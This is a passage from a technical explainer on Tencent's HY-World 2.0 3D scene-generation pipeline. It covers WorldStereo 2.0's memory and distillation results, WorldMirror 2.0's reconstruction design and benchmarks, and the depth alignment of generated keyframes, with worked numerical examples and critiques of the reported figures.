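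For the point cloud, the team reduces the resolution of half the depth maps by averaging neighbouring values. At the edge of the car, a pixel on the bodywork 3 metres away and one on the house front 7 metres away might average to 5 metres, leaving a point in mid-air. The team slightly blurs the depth in another 10% of samples, which also leaves points in mid-air. For half of the real-world samples, it keeps the estimated depth as it is, including the noise.

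The team adds motion blur to the retrieved pictures and changes their colours at random. It also crops both the target and the retrieved pictures so that they share less of the scene.

When the team heavily distorted the point cloud during training, the model stopped relying on it, and the geometry differed from one path to the next. The cloud therefore has to stay accurate enough in training for the model to benefit from following it.

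### Reducing the work to four steps

A diffusion model usually needs dozens of denoising steps for each path. WorldStereo 1.0 used 40 and ran the network twice at each step, with and without the text instruction, to strengthen the instruction's effect. Zhang and colleagues cut this to four steps with one run each, so each path needs 4 network runs instead of 80. On eight H20 GPUs, the time for one clip fell from 173 seconds to 9. At those speeds, 35 paths would take a little over five minutes instead of about 100.

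The method, distribution matching distillation, trains a fast "student" model to produce pictures with the same statistics as the slow model's. The team trains the student with the gradient

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left(\int \bigl(s_{\mathrm{real}}(x_t,t) - s_{\mathrm{fake}}(x_t,t)\bigr)\,\frac{dx_t}{d\theta}\,dz\right).$$

The student has weights $\theta$ and turns random noise $z$ into a picture in four steps. The training program adds noise at level $t$ to that picture to get $x_t$, then passes it to two other networks. Each network calculates a score, the direction to change $x_t$ to make it more typical of a certain set of pictures. That set is the slow model's pictures for $s_{\mathrm{real}}$ and the student's own for $s_{\mathrm{fake}}$. The last factor, $dx_t/d\theta$, converts the difference between the two directions into changes to the student's weights. The formula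 averages over noise levels and starting noise.

Suppose each picture is a single number. The slow model's results cluster around 2 and the student's around 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and we ignore the added noise. If the student produces 3.5, its score is 2 − 3.5 = −1.5 under the slow model and 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 under the student's own distribution. The difference is −1, so training moves the student's results down. A result of 2.5 gives the same difference. Once the student's results also cluster around 2, the two scores cancel and training stops shifting them. Without the student's own score, $s_{\mathrm{fake}}$, training would drive every result towards exactly 2, and the student would lose its variety.

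All three networks start as copies of the model from the second training stage. The network for $s_{\mathrm{real}}$ stays frozen. The network for $s_{\mathrm{fake}}$ has to keep up with the student, so the team updates it five times for every student update.

For version 1.0, Zhang and colleagues distilled only the camera-controlled model and added the memories afterwards, because they had too little data with well-aligned depth to train the memories. They also kept difficult camera paths out of the distillation data, because the distilled model tended to pick up the slow model's faults there, such as oversaturated colours. Version 2.0 no longer needs aligned depth for its retrieved pictures and has more rendered data, so the HY-World team distils the model with both memories in place.

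### How much the memories help

Zhang and colleagues tested consistency on 100 scenes that had real or rendered views along the target path, so they could compare each generated view with the correct one by PSNR. They filled the memory bank with pictures from an overlapping section of the same footage, then removed some at random.

The HY-World team measured version 2.0 with the same kinds of scores, adding its changes one at a time. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above, except the last, which is the "camera poses" row with the retrieved pictures joined along time instead of side by side. The second column of scores covers only the parts of each picture for which a known view supplies points.

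| Version | PSNR | PSNR, known parts | Rotation error | Trajectory error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera control only | 16.13 | 28.81 | 0.396 | 0.071 |
| + both memories | 20.94 | 30.27 | 0.407 | 0.046 |
| + training of feed-forward layers | 21.56 | 30.44 | 0.351 | **0.035** |
| + damaged point clouds | 21.36 | 30.72 | 0.360 | 0.053 |
| + damaged retrieved pictures | 20.86 | 30.66 | 0.322 | 0.067 |
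| + camera poses | 21.06 | 30.58 | 0.329 | 0.048 |
| + twice as many examples per update | 21.63 | 30.76 | **0.296** | 0.041 |
| + distillation | **21.84** | **30.93** | 0.316 | 0.072 |
| Joined along time | 19.83 | 29.77 | 0.545 | 0.114 |

The memories make the largest difference by far. They raise PSNR from 16.13 to 20.94 decibels, which means the typical pixel error falls from about 40 levels out of 255 to about 23. The team added both memories at once, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects, but Zhang and colleagues did separate them for version 1.0. The point cloud raised PSNR from 14.64 to 17.45, and the retrieved pictures then raised it to 18.40. The point cloud also nearly halved the rotation error, from 1.300 to 0.699, while the retrieved pictures increased it slightly, to 0.748. Their relative contributions may differ in version 2.0, where the point cloud no longer grows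 and the retrieved pictures enter the main network.

Joining the retrieved pictures along time gives a picture quality of 19.83 decibels, against 21.06 for the side-by-side layout. Picture quality is still better than in the model without memory, but camera control is worse, with a trajectory error of 0.114 against 0.071. This fits the explanation based on time labels, since a network trained on video would have learned that consecutive frames come from neighbouring camera positions.

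The deliberate damage lowers PSNR from 21.56 to 20.86 and nearly doubles the trajectory error. The team accepts these losses in exchange for robustness, which is reasonable because the test inputs are cleaner than those in actual use. But the team reports no scores on damaged inputs, where the benefit should appear.

Distillation gives the best PSNR, at 21.84, but raises the trajectory error from 0.041 to 0.072, as high as it was before the memories were added. The team calls the camera control comparable, which seems generous because the model's pictures go into a reconstruction that relies on known camera poses. The team also reports slightly better picture quality, but only PSNR improves among its three whole-picture measures. SSIM stays at 0.669, and LPIPS, an error measure based on a neural network's response to the pictures, worsens from 0.156 to 0.165.

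If the team filled the memory bank with real footage, as Zhang and colleagues did, the test measures how well the model uses good references, not whether the views along 35 paths are consistent when the model generated most of the references itself. A direct test would generate all the paths for a scene and compare the pictures wherever two paths show the same surface.

### Reconstructing a scene from one photo

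Another test, closer to that situation, gives the model one photo of a real place and has it generate further views, from which a program builds a point cloud. The team compares this cloud with one made from many real photos of the place. If views from two paths place the same wall at different depths, some points will lie away from the real wall and lower the score.

The scenes come from Tanks-and-Temples and MipNeRF360, two standard collections of photographed places. Zhang and colleagues' original test used four fixed camera paths (three swings and an orbit). They aligned each result with the reference cloud, including its scale, before comparing the two. For version 2.0, the team chose harder paths, in which the camera either makes a full loop around a central object or follows a hand-designed route through a larger scene.

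The reference clouds are "pseudo ground truth", which means another algorithm reconstructed them from the real photos. Zhang and colleagues had used true reference clouds for Tanks-and-Temples. A reconstructed cloud may have gaps, for example on a blank wall, and a correct generated point there would count as an error.

Precision is the share of generated points that lie within a set distance of a reference point. Recall is the share of reference points that have a generated point nearby. The F1 score combines them as

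$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

which is low if either of them is low. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises results over a range of distances. All scores below are percentages, and higher is better.

| Model | Tanks: F1 | Tanks: AUC | Tanks: precision | Tanks: recall | MipNeRF: F1 | MipNeRF: AUC | MipNeRF: precision | MipNeRF: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEVA | 36.73 | 51.03 | 33.59 | 35.34 | 28.75 | 46.81 | 22.38 | 55.63 |
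| Gen3C | 31.24 | 42.44 | 46.73 | 25.51 | 35.26 | 52.10 | 23.28 | **75.37** |
| Lyra | 32.54 | 43.05 | **50.38** | 28.67 | 36.05 | 49.89 | 30.02 | 58.60 |
| FlashWorld | 22.29 | 30.45 | 26.58 | 20.72 | 42.60 | 53.86 | 35.97 | 53.77 |
| WorldStereo 2.0 | 41.43 | 58.19 | 43.62 | 41.02 | **51.27** | **65.79** | **43.19** | 65.32 |
| WorldStereo 2.0, distilled | **43.16** | **60.09** | 40.41 | **44.41** | 50.52 | 65.64 | 42.34 | 64.83 |

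WorldStereo 2.0 balances precision and recall better than competing methods. Gen3C covers more of the reference point cloud than WorldStereo 2.0 on MipNeRF360, but fewer than a quarter of its points are in the right place. Lyra, which produces Gaussians with the help of a video model, is more precise on Tanks-and-Temples but covers much less.

Two of the Tanks-and-Temples F1 scores can't be right as they stand. For any scene, F1 is at most the average of precision and recall, and it equals that average only when the two are the same. With 80% precision and 20% recall, for example, the average is 50% but F1 is only 32%. The rule still holds after averaging over scenes:

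$$\overline{F_1} \le \frac{\overline{P}+\overline{R}}{2}.$$

The table gives SEVA an F1 score of 36.73, which is above its limit of (33.59 + 35.34) / 2 = 34.47. The distilled model's score of 43.16 is also above its limit of (40.41 + 44.41) / 2 = 42.41. The other ten F1 scores are within their limits. Either at least one number in each of these two rows is wrong, or the team averaged the columns over different sets of scenes. The *HY-World 2.0* model card, which the team updated in May 2026, repeats both rows.

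WorldStereo 2.0 still leads despite the error, since its AUC is also well above SEVA's. But the error makes the distilled model's small F1 advantage over the full model unreliable. If the precision and recall figures are correct, the distilled model's F1 is at most 42.41, and its advantage is at most one percentage point.

The comparison doesn't include version 1.0. That version scored 57.8% on Tanks-and-Temples and 40.6% on MipNeRF360 in Zhang and colleagues' test, but that test used different paths and some different reference clouds, so the scores can't be used to tell whether version 2.0 improved. The comparison also doesn't measure consistency alone, because a model that invents a perfectly consistent back for a statue still loses points if the real statue has a different one.

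### An outside comparison and a different approach

*Valerant* compares finished Gaussian scenes from HY-World 2.0 with those from its own system, which extends a scene by generating video one movement at a time. Judges saw the same starting picture and five views from each scene, without knowing which system made it, and had to choose one scene. People preferred HY-World 2.0 in 16.67% of cases, and a vision-language model preferred it in 20%. *Valerant* attributes the result mainly to HY-World 2.0's weaker consistency between views, which it traces to errors that spread from the panorama.

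This is a poor result for HY-World 2.0, but it comes from a competitor and may rest on only a few judgements, since the percentages are exactly one-sixth and one-fifth. The judges considered realism and rendering quality as well as consistency, so their choices can't show whether the keyframes were inconsistent with one another or something went wrong in the panorama or the final reconstruction.

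Yin and colleagues avoid the problem of path order by generating four new panoramas together, so that each can influence the others while they form. To test this, they trained a version that generated the four separately. Both versions received a drawing of the source panorama's points, much like WorldStereo's point-cloud memory. Joint generation raised PSNR from 18.27 to 20.16 decibels. In one example, two separately generated panoramas showed different versions of the same structure, while the jointly generated ones agreed.

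The gain suggests that a shared point cloud alone isn't enough, which also supports WorldStereo 2.0's use of retrieved pictures, though Yin and colleagues didn't compare the two methods directly. Joint generation takes a lot of computation as the number of views grows, so they let the panoramas exchange information in only half of the network's 60 layers. To choose the layers, they switched off the exchange in one layer at a time and measured how much picture quality fell. The reduced version ran almost 1.8 times as fast and lost no more than about 0.33 decibels.

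## Reconstructing a real place from photos or video

If a user supplies a video of a real courtyard instead of a prompt, HY-World 2.0 skips the panorama, the camera planning and the keyframes. It runs only WorldMirror 2.0, a model with about 1.2 billion parameters that works out where the camera was for each frame and how far away everything in the frame was.

Every point and Gaussian in WorldMirror 2.0's output comes from a pixel in one of the input pictures, so if nobody filmed the strip of wall behind the well, the finished scene has a hole there. The technical report, *HY-World 2.0*, describes no step that would find the hole and pass it to the view generator.

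### What a video clip delivers

The *HY-World 2.0* model card advertises this part of the system as "Capture a video, get a digital twin." According to the usage documentation, Tencent's *HunyuanWorld 2.0*, the program by default samples one frame per second and keeps at most 32, taking the camera's motion into account. A 90-second walk around the courtyard provides 90 frames, so nearly two-thirds go unused. The remaining frames are about three seconds apart on average, or 1.5 metres at a slow walk of half a metre per second. Filming a longer route widens these gaps unless the user raises the limit.

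The user gets a coloured point cloud of up to 2 million points, a scene of up to 5 million Gaussians, and a file of camera poses and lens data. Each picture also gets a depth map and a map of surface normals, the directions surfaces face. The documentation lists no mesh, so nothing in these files stops a character from walking through the well, which isn't a separate object either. By default, the program removes the sky because it has no usable depth, so a visitor who looks up sees an empty background.

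The files don't reliably give sizes in metres. The HY-World team notes that the depths from WorldMirror 2.0 have an ambiguous scale. This is because a courtyard and a tabletop model of it can look the same in pictures. Someone who needs real dimensions can measure one object and rescale the scene. If a door is 2 metres high but 0.5 units high in the scene, every distance has to be multiplied by four.

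### From pictures to tokens

Older reconstruction software finds the same details in several pictures, then repeatedly adjusts the camera poses and 3D points until they agree. WorldMirror is a feed-forward network, which means it predicts the structure in one pass without optimising for each scene. Version 2.0 builds on version 1.0, which Liu, Min and colleagues (2025) describe in *WorldMirror*. They started from the trained weights of VGGT, an earlier feed-forward network, and added new kinds of input and output.

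The network cuts each picture into square patches and turns each patch into a token. Tencent crops pictures to multiples of 14 pixels, which indicates that a patch is 14 pixels wide. A 378 × 518 pixel picture therefore gives 27 × 37 = 999 tokens.

The user can also supply measurements, which Liu and colleagues call priors. These can be camera poses, depth maps from a laser scanner or depth camera, and intrinsics, meaning the lens's focal length and the position of its optical centre in the picture. The tokens for picture $i$ are

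$$T_i = [\,T_i^{\mathrm{cam}},\; T_i^{\mathrm{intr}},\; T_i^{\mathrm{img}} + T_i^{\mathrm{depth}}\,].$$

A pose is seven numbers, which a small network turns into one token, $T_i^{\mathrm{cam}}$. The intrinsics are four numbers and also become one token. A depth map has a value for every pixel, so the network cuts it into the same patches as the picture and adds each depth token to the image token for the same patch. The example picture now has 1,001 tokens instead of 999. Appending the depth tokens to the sequence would nearly double that. When Liu and colleagues tried it, this part of the network needed 53% more computation and the results were no better.

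They also tried describing each camera by a ray through every pixel, much as WorldStereo 2.0 does. The single pose token scored slightly higher on an average of several measures, 61.06 against 60.44, and added about an eighth as many parameters.

Most users won't have all these measurements. During training, Liu and colleagues left out each kind of prior half the time so that the network would work with any combination. When they always supplied the priors in training, the error on one set of indoor scenes rose from 0.044 to 0.068 in tests without priors, and fell only from 0.018 to 0.015 in tests with all of them.

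### Five outputs from one pass

The tokens then pass through attention layers. Some connect patches within one picture, and others connect patches across all the pictures. A patch showing the door handle can draw on patches that show the handle from other positions, which is how the network gets information about distance.

Separate output networks, called heads, turn the processed tokens into five results. One predicts each camera's position, rotation and field of view. The others predict a depth, a 3D position, a surface normal and a Gaussian for every pixel. Some of these predictions overlap, because a pixel's depth and the camera parameters also determine its 3D position. The point cloud the user receives comes from the depth maps.

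The Gaussian head predicts its own depth map to place the Gaussians, and also predicts their shape, opacity and colour. Thirty-two pictures of 952 by 714 pixels produce almost 22 million Gaussians, many of them covering the same surfaces. The program divides space into small cubes and averages the Gaussians in each cube to reduce their number.

Liu and colleagues trained this head by withholding some pictures of each scene. The network built Gaussians from the rest, and a renderer drew them from both the given and the withheld viewpoints. The withheld viewpoints are needed because an error in a Gaussian's depth shows only from another viewpoint. When training used only the given viewpoints for rendering, PSNR on scenes with two input pictures fell from 20.29 to 18.51 decibels.

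### Why larger pictures broke version 1.0

Version 1.0 labels each patch with its row and column number, using the same rotary position embedding as WorldStereo 2.0. Liu and colleagues trained it on pictures of 100,000 to 250,000 pixels, at most twice as wide as they were high. The widest were about 707 pixels, or 50 patches, across. A picture 1,036 pixels wide has 74 patches per row, so the last 24 columns have numbers that never occurred in training.

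Version 2.0 uses positions between −1 and 1 instead. For patch $i$ in a row of $n$ patches, counting from zero, the position is

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{2i+1}{n} - 1.$$

With eight patches, the positions run from −0.875 to 0.875, and with 16 they run from −0.9375 to 0.9375. A door a quarter of the way across the picture is near −0.5 in both cases. A larger picture has more positions, but they all still fall between −1 and 1. The HY-World team took the idea from DINOv3, an image network.

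The drawback of this change is that the distance between neighbouring patches now varies, from 0.25 in the row of eight to 0.125 in the row of 16. The network has to learn to handle different spacings, and for version 2.0 the team widened the range of training image sizes to between 50,000 and 500,000 pixels.

### Correcting depth with surface normals

In version 1.0, the depth and normal heads learned separately, so a depth map could describe a bumpy wall while the normal map described a flat one. Version 2.0 adds a loss that connects them. The training program lifts the predicted depths to points $P$ and calculates the normal from how $P$ changes between neighbouring pixels:

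$$\tilde{N} = \mathrm{normalize}\left(\frac{\partial P}{\partial u} \times \frac{\partial P}{\partial v}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{d2n} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{V}} \arccos\bigl(\tilde{N}(x)\cdot\hat{N}(x)\bigr).$$

The cross product gives the surface normal, the direction at right angles to the surface. The loss is the average angle between this normal and the correct one, $\hat{N}$, over $\mathcal{V}$, the set of pixels with valid depth.

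Suppose a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels faces a wall 4 metres away. Neighbouring pixels show spots 8 millimetres apart on the wall. If the predicted depth also grows by 8 millimetres from one pixel to the next, the depth is wrong by only 0.2%, but the predicted surface tilts by 45°. This error barely changes a loss on depth but greatly increases the new loss.

In scenes rendered with Unreal Engine, the team calculates the correct normals from the exact depth. Real footage often has noisy or incomplete depth, so there the team uses pseudo-labels, which are another network's predictions treated as correct answers.

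Depth predictions from that other network could have been inconsistent, because it processes one picture at a time. It might put the courtyard wall at 4 metres in one picture and 4.4 in the next, and the training data would then contain two walls. The *HY-World 2.0* technical report describes such errors as layers in the point cloud. Normals avoid the problem because multiplying every depth by 1.1 leaves them unchanged. The network can predict that the wall faces south in both pictures even if its depth estimates would differ.

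For the same reason, normals can't show how far away the wall is. Two parallel walls have the same normals, so the network still needs measured or rendered depth to learn distances. The pseudo-labels mainly improve the shape of each surface.

### Pixels without a usable depth

Sky, glass and the edges of objects often have no reliable depth. Version 1.0 gave each pixel a confidence score and left users to choose a cut-off. Version 2.0 has another head that predicts the probability that a pixel's depth is valid. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer. For a sky pixel, where the right answer is "invalid", predicting a 90% chance of valid depth gives a penalty of $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.3$, while predicting 10% gives about 0.1.

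Rendered scenes come with exact labels for this head. For real scenes, the team marks sky, extreme depths and large jumps in depth as invalid. These labels are only approximate, because a large jump in depth can be real, like the one between the well and the wall in the courtyard. By default, the program combines the head's prediction with a separate sky detector and also removes points at sharp edges.

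### Filling the memory during training

Attention across pictures takes a lot of memory. For version 1.0, the size and number of training pictures varied independently, so each GPU needed enough memory for the largest number of the largest pictures. Part of that memory went unused most of the time.

For version 2.0, the team fixes the number of tokens per GPU and chooses the picture size first. With $t$ tokens per picture, the maximum number of pictures is

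$$N_{\max} = \min\left(N_{\mathrm{cap}},\; \left\lfloor \frac{T_{\max}}{t} \right\rfloor\right).$$

In the technical report's example, a GPU can take at most 25,000 tokens and 48 pictures. The token limit allows 25 pictures of 378 by 518 pixels, but only nine of 500,000 pixels each. At 50,000 pixels each, 98 pictures would fit within the token limit, so the 48-picture limit applies. If a scene uses fewer pictures than the maximum, the program fills the remaining space with pictures from other scenes.

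Training has three stages. The first uses each dataset's own labels, the second adds the loss on normals and uses a larger share of rendered scenes, and the third trains only the Gaussian head. Liu and colleagues had already found that training the geometry before the Gaussians, rather than training everything together, halved one of their measures of point error.

### Accuracy at three picture sizes

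The HY-World team tested both versions at low (182 × 252), medium (378 × 518) and high (756 × 1036) resolution. High-resolution pictures have about 783,000 pixels, well above the largest training size.

For camera poses, the test compares pairs of pictures from RealEstate10K, a collection of property videos. The usual error $e$ for a pair is the larger of two angles, one for the camera's rotation and one for the direction in which it moved. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of pairs with an error below $\tau$ degrees, the score is

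$$\mathrm{AUC@30} = \frac{1}{30}\int_0^{30} F(\tau)\,d\tau = 1 - \frac{\text{average of }\min(e, 30)}{30}.$$

The point errors in the table are average distances from a predicted point to the nearest true point. Researchers usually measure these in metres for 7-Scenes and NRGBD, which contain indoor scenes, and in millimetres for DTU, which contains small objects. The surface-normal error is in degrees, and PSNR compares rendered new views with real pictures. Higher is better for the pose score and PSNR, and lower is better for the rest. π³ is a competing feed-forward network, which the team tested at medium resolution.

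| Measure | 1.0 low | 1.0 medium | 1.0 high | 2.0 low | 2.0 medium | 2.0 high | π³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera pose, AUC@30 (%) | 80.55 | 86.13 | 66.29 | 83.43 | 86.48 | **86.89** | 85.90 |
| Relative depth error | 0.225 | 0.178 | 0.195 | 0.199 | 0.167 | 0.162 | **0.151** |
| 7-Scenes point error | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.079 | 0.041 | **0.033** | 0.037 | 0.048 |
| NRGBD point error | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.077 | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.046 | **0.026** |
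| DTU point error | 1.476 | 1.017 | 2.271 | 1.352 | 1.005 | **0.845** | 1.198 |
| ScanNet normal error | 14.4 | 13.8 | 17.6 | 12.7 | **12.3** | 12.5 | – |
| New views, PSNR (dB) | 20.38 | **21.34** | 17.78 | 20.14 | 20.07 | 19.98 | – |

Version 2.0 fixes the problem with large pictures. At high resolution, the pose score rises from 66.29 to 86.89, which means that the average error falls from about 10° to 4°, counting any error above 30° as 30°. The error on 7-Scenes falls from 7.9 centimetres to 3.7.

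However, a user of version 1.0 could have avoided most of this problem by shrinking the pictures. At medium resolution, version 1.0 scored 86.13 on camera poses, less than one point below version 2.0's best. Larger pictures help more convincingly on DTU, where fine detail matters and the error falls from 1.005 at medium resolution to 0.845 at high. On 7-Scenes, NRGBD and ScanNet, version 2.0 is slightly worse at high resolution than at medium, although the technical report says that it maintains or improves its performance on every benchmark.

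The results also don't show how much of the improvement comes from the new position numbers. Version 2.0 trained on pictures up to twice as large, with more data and different losses, and the team didn't test the changes one at a time. Retraining version 1.0 on the larger pictures with its old position numbers would be a useful comparison.

Performance above the training range matters in ordinary use because the program's default settings can exceed that range. The default limit is 952 pixels on the longest side, so a common 4:3 picture becomes 952 by 714, or about 680,000 pixels. The *HY-World 2.0* model card lists a supported range of 50,000 to 500,000 pixels. The high-resolution tests suggest that the default is safe.

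### Where version 2.0 doesn't lead

At medium resolution, PSNR for new views fell from 21.34 in version 1.0 to 20.07 in version 2.0, which means the typical pixel error is about 16% larger. SSIM and LPIPS also got slightly worse. At high resolution, version 2.0 beats version 1.0 on all three measures. The technical report correctly describes version 2.0 as stable across resolutions, but doesn't explain why it scores lower than version 1.0 at medium resolution.

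The lower score matters most to people who use the Gaussians directly. It has less effect when HY-World 2.0 generates a world, because that process uses WorldMirror 2.0 for depth and trains the Gaussians separately. A short optimisation can improve the predicted Gaussians, at least in version 1.0. Liu and colleagues adjusted them for 1,000 steps on scenes with 64 pictures, which raised PSNR from 21.25 to 23.86 decibels in 45 seconds.

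π³ has a much smaller point error on NRGBD, 0.026 against 0.039 for version 2.0 at medium resolution. It also leads on relative depth error, with 0.151 against 0.162 for version 2.0's best result. The technical report's caption attributes the depth scores to RealEstate10K, but this appears to be a mistake. The relative depth error it gives for each of the five competing networks equals the average of that network's four scores in Liu and colleagues' depth tests. Those tests used indoor pictures from NYUv2, driving videos from KITTI, and both single pictures and video from Sintel, an animated film.

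π³ is stronger on the driving videos, where its error was 0.038, against 0.063 for version 1.0. On the indoor pictures, the two were close, with errors of 0.054 for π³ and 0.052 for version 1.0. Liu and colleagues say that their network does less well on driving and moving scenes because its training data included too few of them. It works better on a quiet courtyard than on a busy street, where a passing car may appear in a different place in each frame.

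### What extra measurements add

Version 2.0's error on 7-Scenes at high resolution falls from 0.037 to 0.012 when it is given camera poses, intrinsics and depth maps. This is its best result on that dataset, but the depth maps already contain much of the geometry it has to reconstruct. The result reflects how well the network combines measurements with images, and a user with only a phone video shouldn't expect an error this low.

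Liu and colleagues tested each measurement separately with version 1.0. Poses helped most on 7-Scenes, cutting the error from 0.043 to 0.023, while intrinsics reduced it only to 0.042. Depth helped most on DTU. It also reduced the 7-Scenes error to 0.038 in their main results. But in a later test of noisy inputs, exact depth maps raised the error from 0.044 to 0.058. They don't explain the contradiction, so it's unclear whether depth maps help with rooms.

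The same test suggests that supplying a wrong focal length can be worse than supplying no measurements. When Liu and colleagues scaled the intrinsics to 60% of their true values, the error on DTU rose to 2.691, compared with 0.982 when they supplied no measurements. A user who doesn't know the focal length should probably leave it out.

Camera rotations that were wrong by 40° raised the 7-Scenes error only from 0.022 to 0.025. Liu and colleagues say they turned the cameras clockwise by a fixed angle. If they turned them all the same way, the cameras' orientations relative to each other may have changed little, which would make this an easier test than random errors.

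Intrinsics alone can't geometrically resolve the ambiguity in metric scale, although the technical report says that they do. The focal length fixes the proportions between width and depth, but the size of the courtyard has to come from another measurement or from what the network has learned about ordinary objects.

Two other networks, Pow3R and MapAnything, also accept such measurements. The HY-World team compared them with both versions of WorldMirror at high resolution, averaging results over 7-Scenes, NRGBD and DTU. Version 2.0 performed best under every condition, and its lead was largest when it received poses or all the measurements. Pow3R was at a disadvantage because its developers designed it for two pictures, so the team had to align its results to cover more. High resolution may also have favoured version 2.0, since the other networks may share version 1.0's trouble with large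 pictures.

### Speed and memory

Version 2.0 can store most of its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 and split the work across several GPUs. The table shows the time and the memory per GPU for pictures of 518 by 378 pixels on Nvidia H20s.

| Pictures | One GPU, 32-bit | One GPU, mostly 16-bit | Four GPUs, all improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.45 s, 25.0 GB | 2.11 s, 15.1 GB | 0.93 s, 14.0 GB |
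| 64 | 6.27 s, 38.6 GB | 5.65 s, 25.1 GB | 2.20 s, 24.7 GB |
| 128 | 18.00 s, 59.3 GB | 16.96 s, 41.7 GB | 5.60 s, 42.7 GB |
| 256 | out of memory | 56.96 s, 75.1 GB | 17.52 s, 78.8 GB |

Using 16-bit numbers reduces the memory needed. Four GPUs process 128 pictures about three times as fast as one, but each uses slightly more memory than a single GPU working with 16-bit numbers. Adding GPUs therefore doesn't let a user reconstruct from many more pictures. Doubling the number of pictures more than doubles the time, because the attention layers compare patches across all of them.

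The memory saving may be smaller than it appears in the table. The 32-bit column, which represents how version 1.0 ran, shows 38.6 GB for 64 pictures. Liu and colleagues reported only 17.8 GB for version 1.0 with the same number of pictures, resolution and type of GPU. They also fitted 256 pictures into 60.5 GB, while the newer test ran out of memory at that number. The two tests may have used different precision or software settings.

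The default settings are fairly demanding for a home user. Thirty-two pictures of 952 by 714 pixels have about as many patches as 111 of the pictures in the table, so they probably need more than the 24 GB of memory on an RTX 4090. At 518 by 378 pixels, 32 pictures would fit, since they take about 15 GB, and they should need only a few seconds.

### Tests and use by others

*SpatialBench* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 versions of reconstruction models on 546 scenes from 19 datasets. Every model received the same preselected input frames, which makes the comparison fairer than combining results from separate papers. The benchmark includes WorldMirror but cites Liu and colleagues' paper for it, so it probably tested version 1.0.

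Peng and colleagues found that networks like WorldMirror, which let every picture influence every other, gave the most accurate results. Models with a limited memory were less accurate but could process much longer videos. None of the models did well at everything. The most persistent failures were on footage from cameras on people's heads and robots' wrists, and the researchers concluded that more of the usual training data wouldn't solve this. When they trained a network on 5.5 million frames from such cameras, its depth score with a few input pictures was 47% better than that of DA3-Giant, a leading general model.

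Yin and colleagues use WorldMirror 2.0 to reconstruct scenes from the panoramas their own model generates. This shows that the released network works as part of another system. However, they didn't compare it with other reconstruction networks, and some of them also worked on HY-World 2.0.

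## Fusing the generated views into one 3D scene

If WorldNav plans all 35 paths and WorldStereo 2.0 generates 21 keyframes on each, they produce 735 pictures of an imaginary street. Each has a camera pose but no depth. The last stage, world composition, combines the pictures into one 3D scene. Estimating and aligning the depth takes 102 seconds on H20 GPUs.

### Estimating depth for the keyframes

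HY-World 2.0 passes a selection of the keyframes to WorldMirror 2.0, along with ordinary views cut from the panorama. It also supplies the pose for each image, since WorldNav has already chosen the poses. WorldMirror 2.0 returns a depth map and a surface normal map for each keyframe.

*HY-World 2.0* compares the team's own network, WorldMirror 2.0, with MapAnything and Depth Anything 3, using the same pictures and poses for all three. WorldMirror 2.0 produces the most coherent point clouds in the paper's examples, though the team compared them only by eye. WorldMirror 2.0 still has trouble with difficult outdoor scenes.

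The depth maps still have an uncertain scale even though the camera poses are known, because WorldMirror 2.0 learned to predict depth from examples rather than calculate it from how far, for example, a door handle shifts between two pictures. The handle may also shift by the wrong amount in the generated pictures. Without a correction, the merged point cloud could contain several copies of the same wall.

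### Fitting each frame to the panorama

HY-World 2.0 brings the frames onto one scale using the panoramic point cloud that WorldNav made during planning. It renders the cloud from each keyframe's pose, which gives a guidance depth wherever a point lands. It then searches for a correction that makes the network's predicted depth agree with the guidance depth.

Many pixels would spoil the comparison. When the camera looks at the parked car from the pavement, for example, points from the side facing the road show through, so the guidance there is too deep. A pixel counts only if it passes all of these tests:

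- WorldMirror 2.0 has enough confidence in its depth, and the pixel isn't a stray one at the edge of an object.
- The panoramic cloud provides a depth there, again away from stray edges.
- The two surface normals differ by no more than 90°.
- The two depths don't disagree far more than they do elsewhere in the picture.
- SAM3, the model that outlines objects, doesn't mark the pixel as sky.

The test on normals removes surfaces that face roughly opposite ways, but it is loose enough to pass a tilt of 60°. The team added the test on relative depth to handle occlusion, so that test should remove most of the points that show through the car.

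For the remaining pixels, the program fits a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$. The technical report writes the fit in terms of depth, but a footnote explains that the program actually uses disparity, which is 1 divided by depth:

$$\frac{1}{D^a} = \gamma\,\frac{1}{D^m} + \beta.$$

Here $D^m$ is WorldMirror 2.0's depth and $D^a$ is the aligned depth.

Suppose that, from one keyframe in the courtyard, the panorama's points put the well 2 metres away and a wall 5 metres away. WorldMirror 2.0 puts them at 1 and 4. The network's disparities are therefore 1 and 0.25, and they should be 0.5 and 0.2. This gives

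$$\gamma = \frac{0.5-0.2}{1-0.25} = 0.4, \qquad \beta = 0.5 - 0.4 \times 1 = 0.1.$$

The program applies the same two numbers to every pixel in the frame, including those without guidance. If the keyframe shows a bucket that was hidden from the panorama's viewpoint, and the network estimates its depth as 2, its disparity changes from 0.5 to 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.3, which places it 3.33 metres away. A fit on depth itself would also match the well and the wall exactly, but it would add 1 metre everywhere and place the bucket at 3 metres.

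The team chose disparity because it aligns the foreground better. A 10-centimetre error at 2 metres changes the disparity about a hundred times as much as the same error at 20 metres, so the fit depends mostly on nearby objects. Distant depths are less certain as a result. If $\beta$ is too large by 0.01, an object that belongs at 5 metres moves to 4.76 metres, while one that belongs at 50 metres moves to 33 metres.

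The masks don't catch every bad pixel, so the program fits the line with RANSAC (random sample consensus). In its basic form, RANSAC picks two pixels at random, draws a line through them, and counts how many other pixels lie close to that line. It repeats this many times and keeps the line with the most nearby pixels. If 20% of the pixels are bad, a random pair has a 64% chance of containing two good ones, and the chance that ten pairs all include a bad pixel is about 1 in 27,000. An ordinary least-squares fit would let the bad pixels pull the line away from the rest.

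### Replacing bad fits

A fit can still fail when few pixels have guidance, for example when the camera is close to the back of the car. The program looks for these failures by comparing the fits from all frames.

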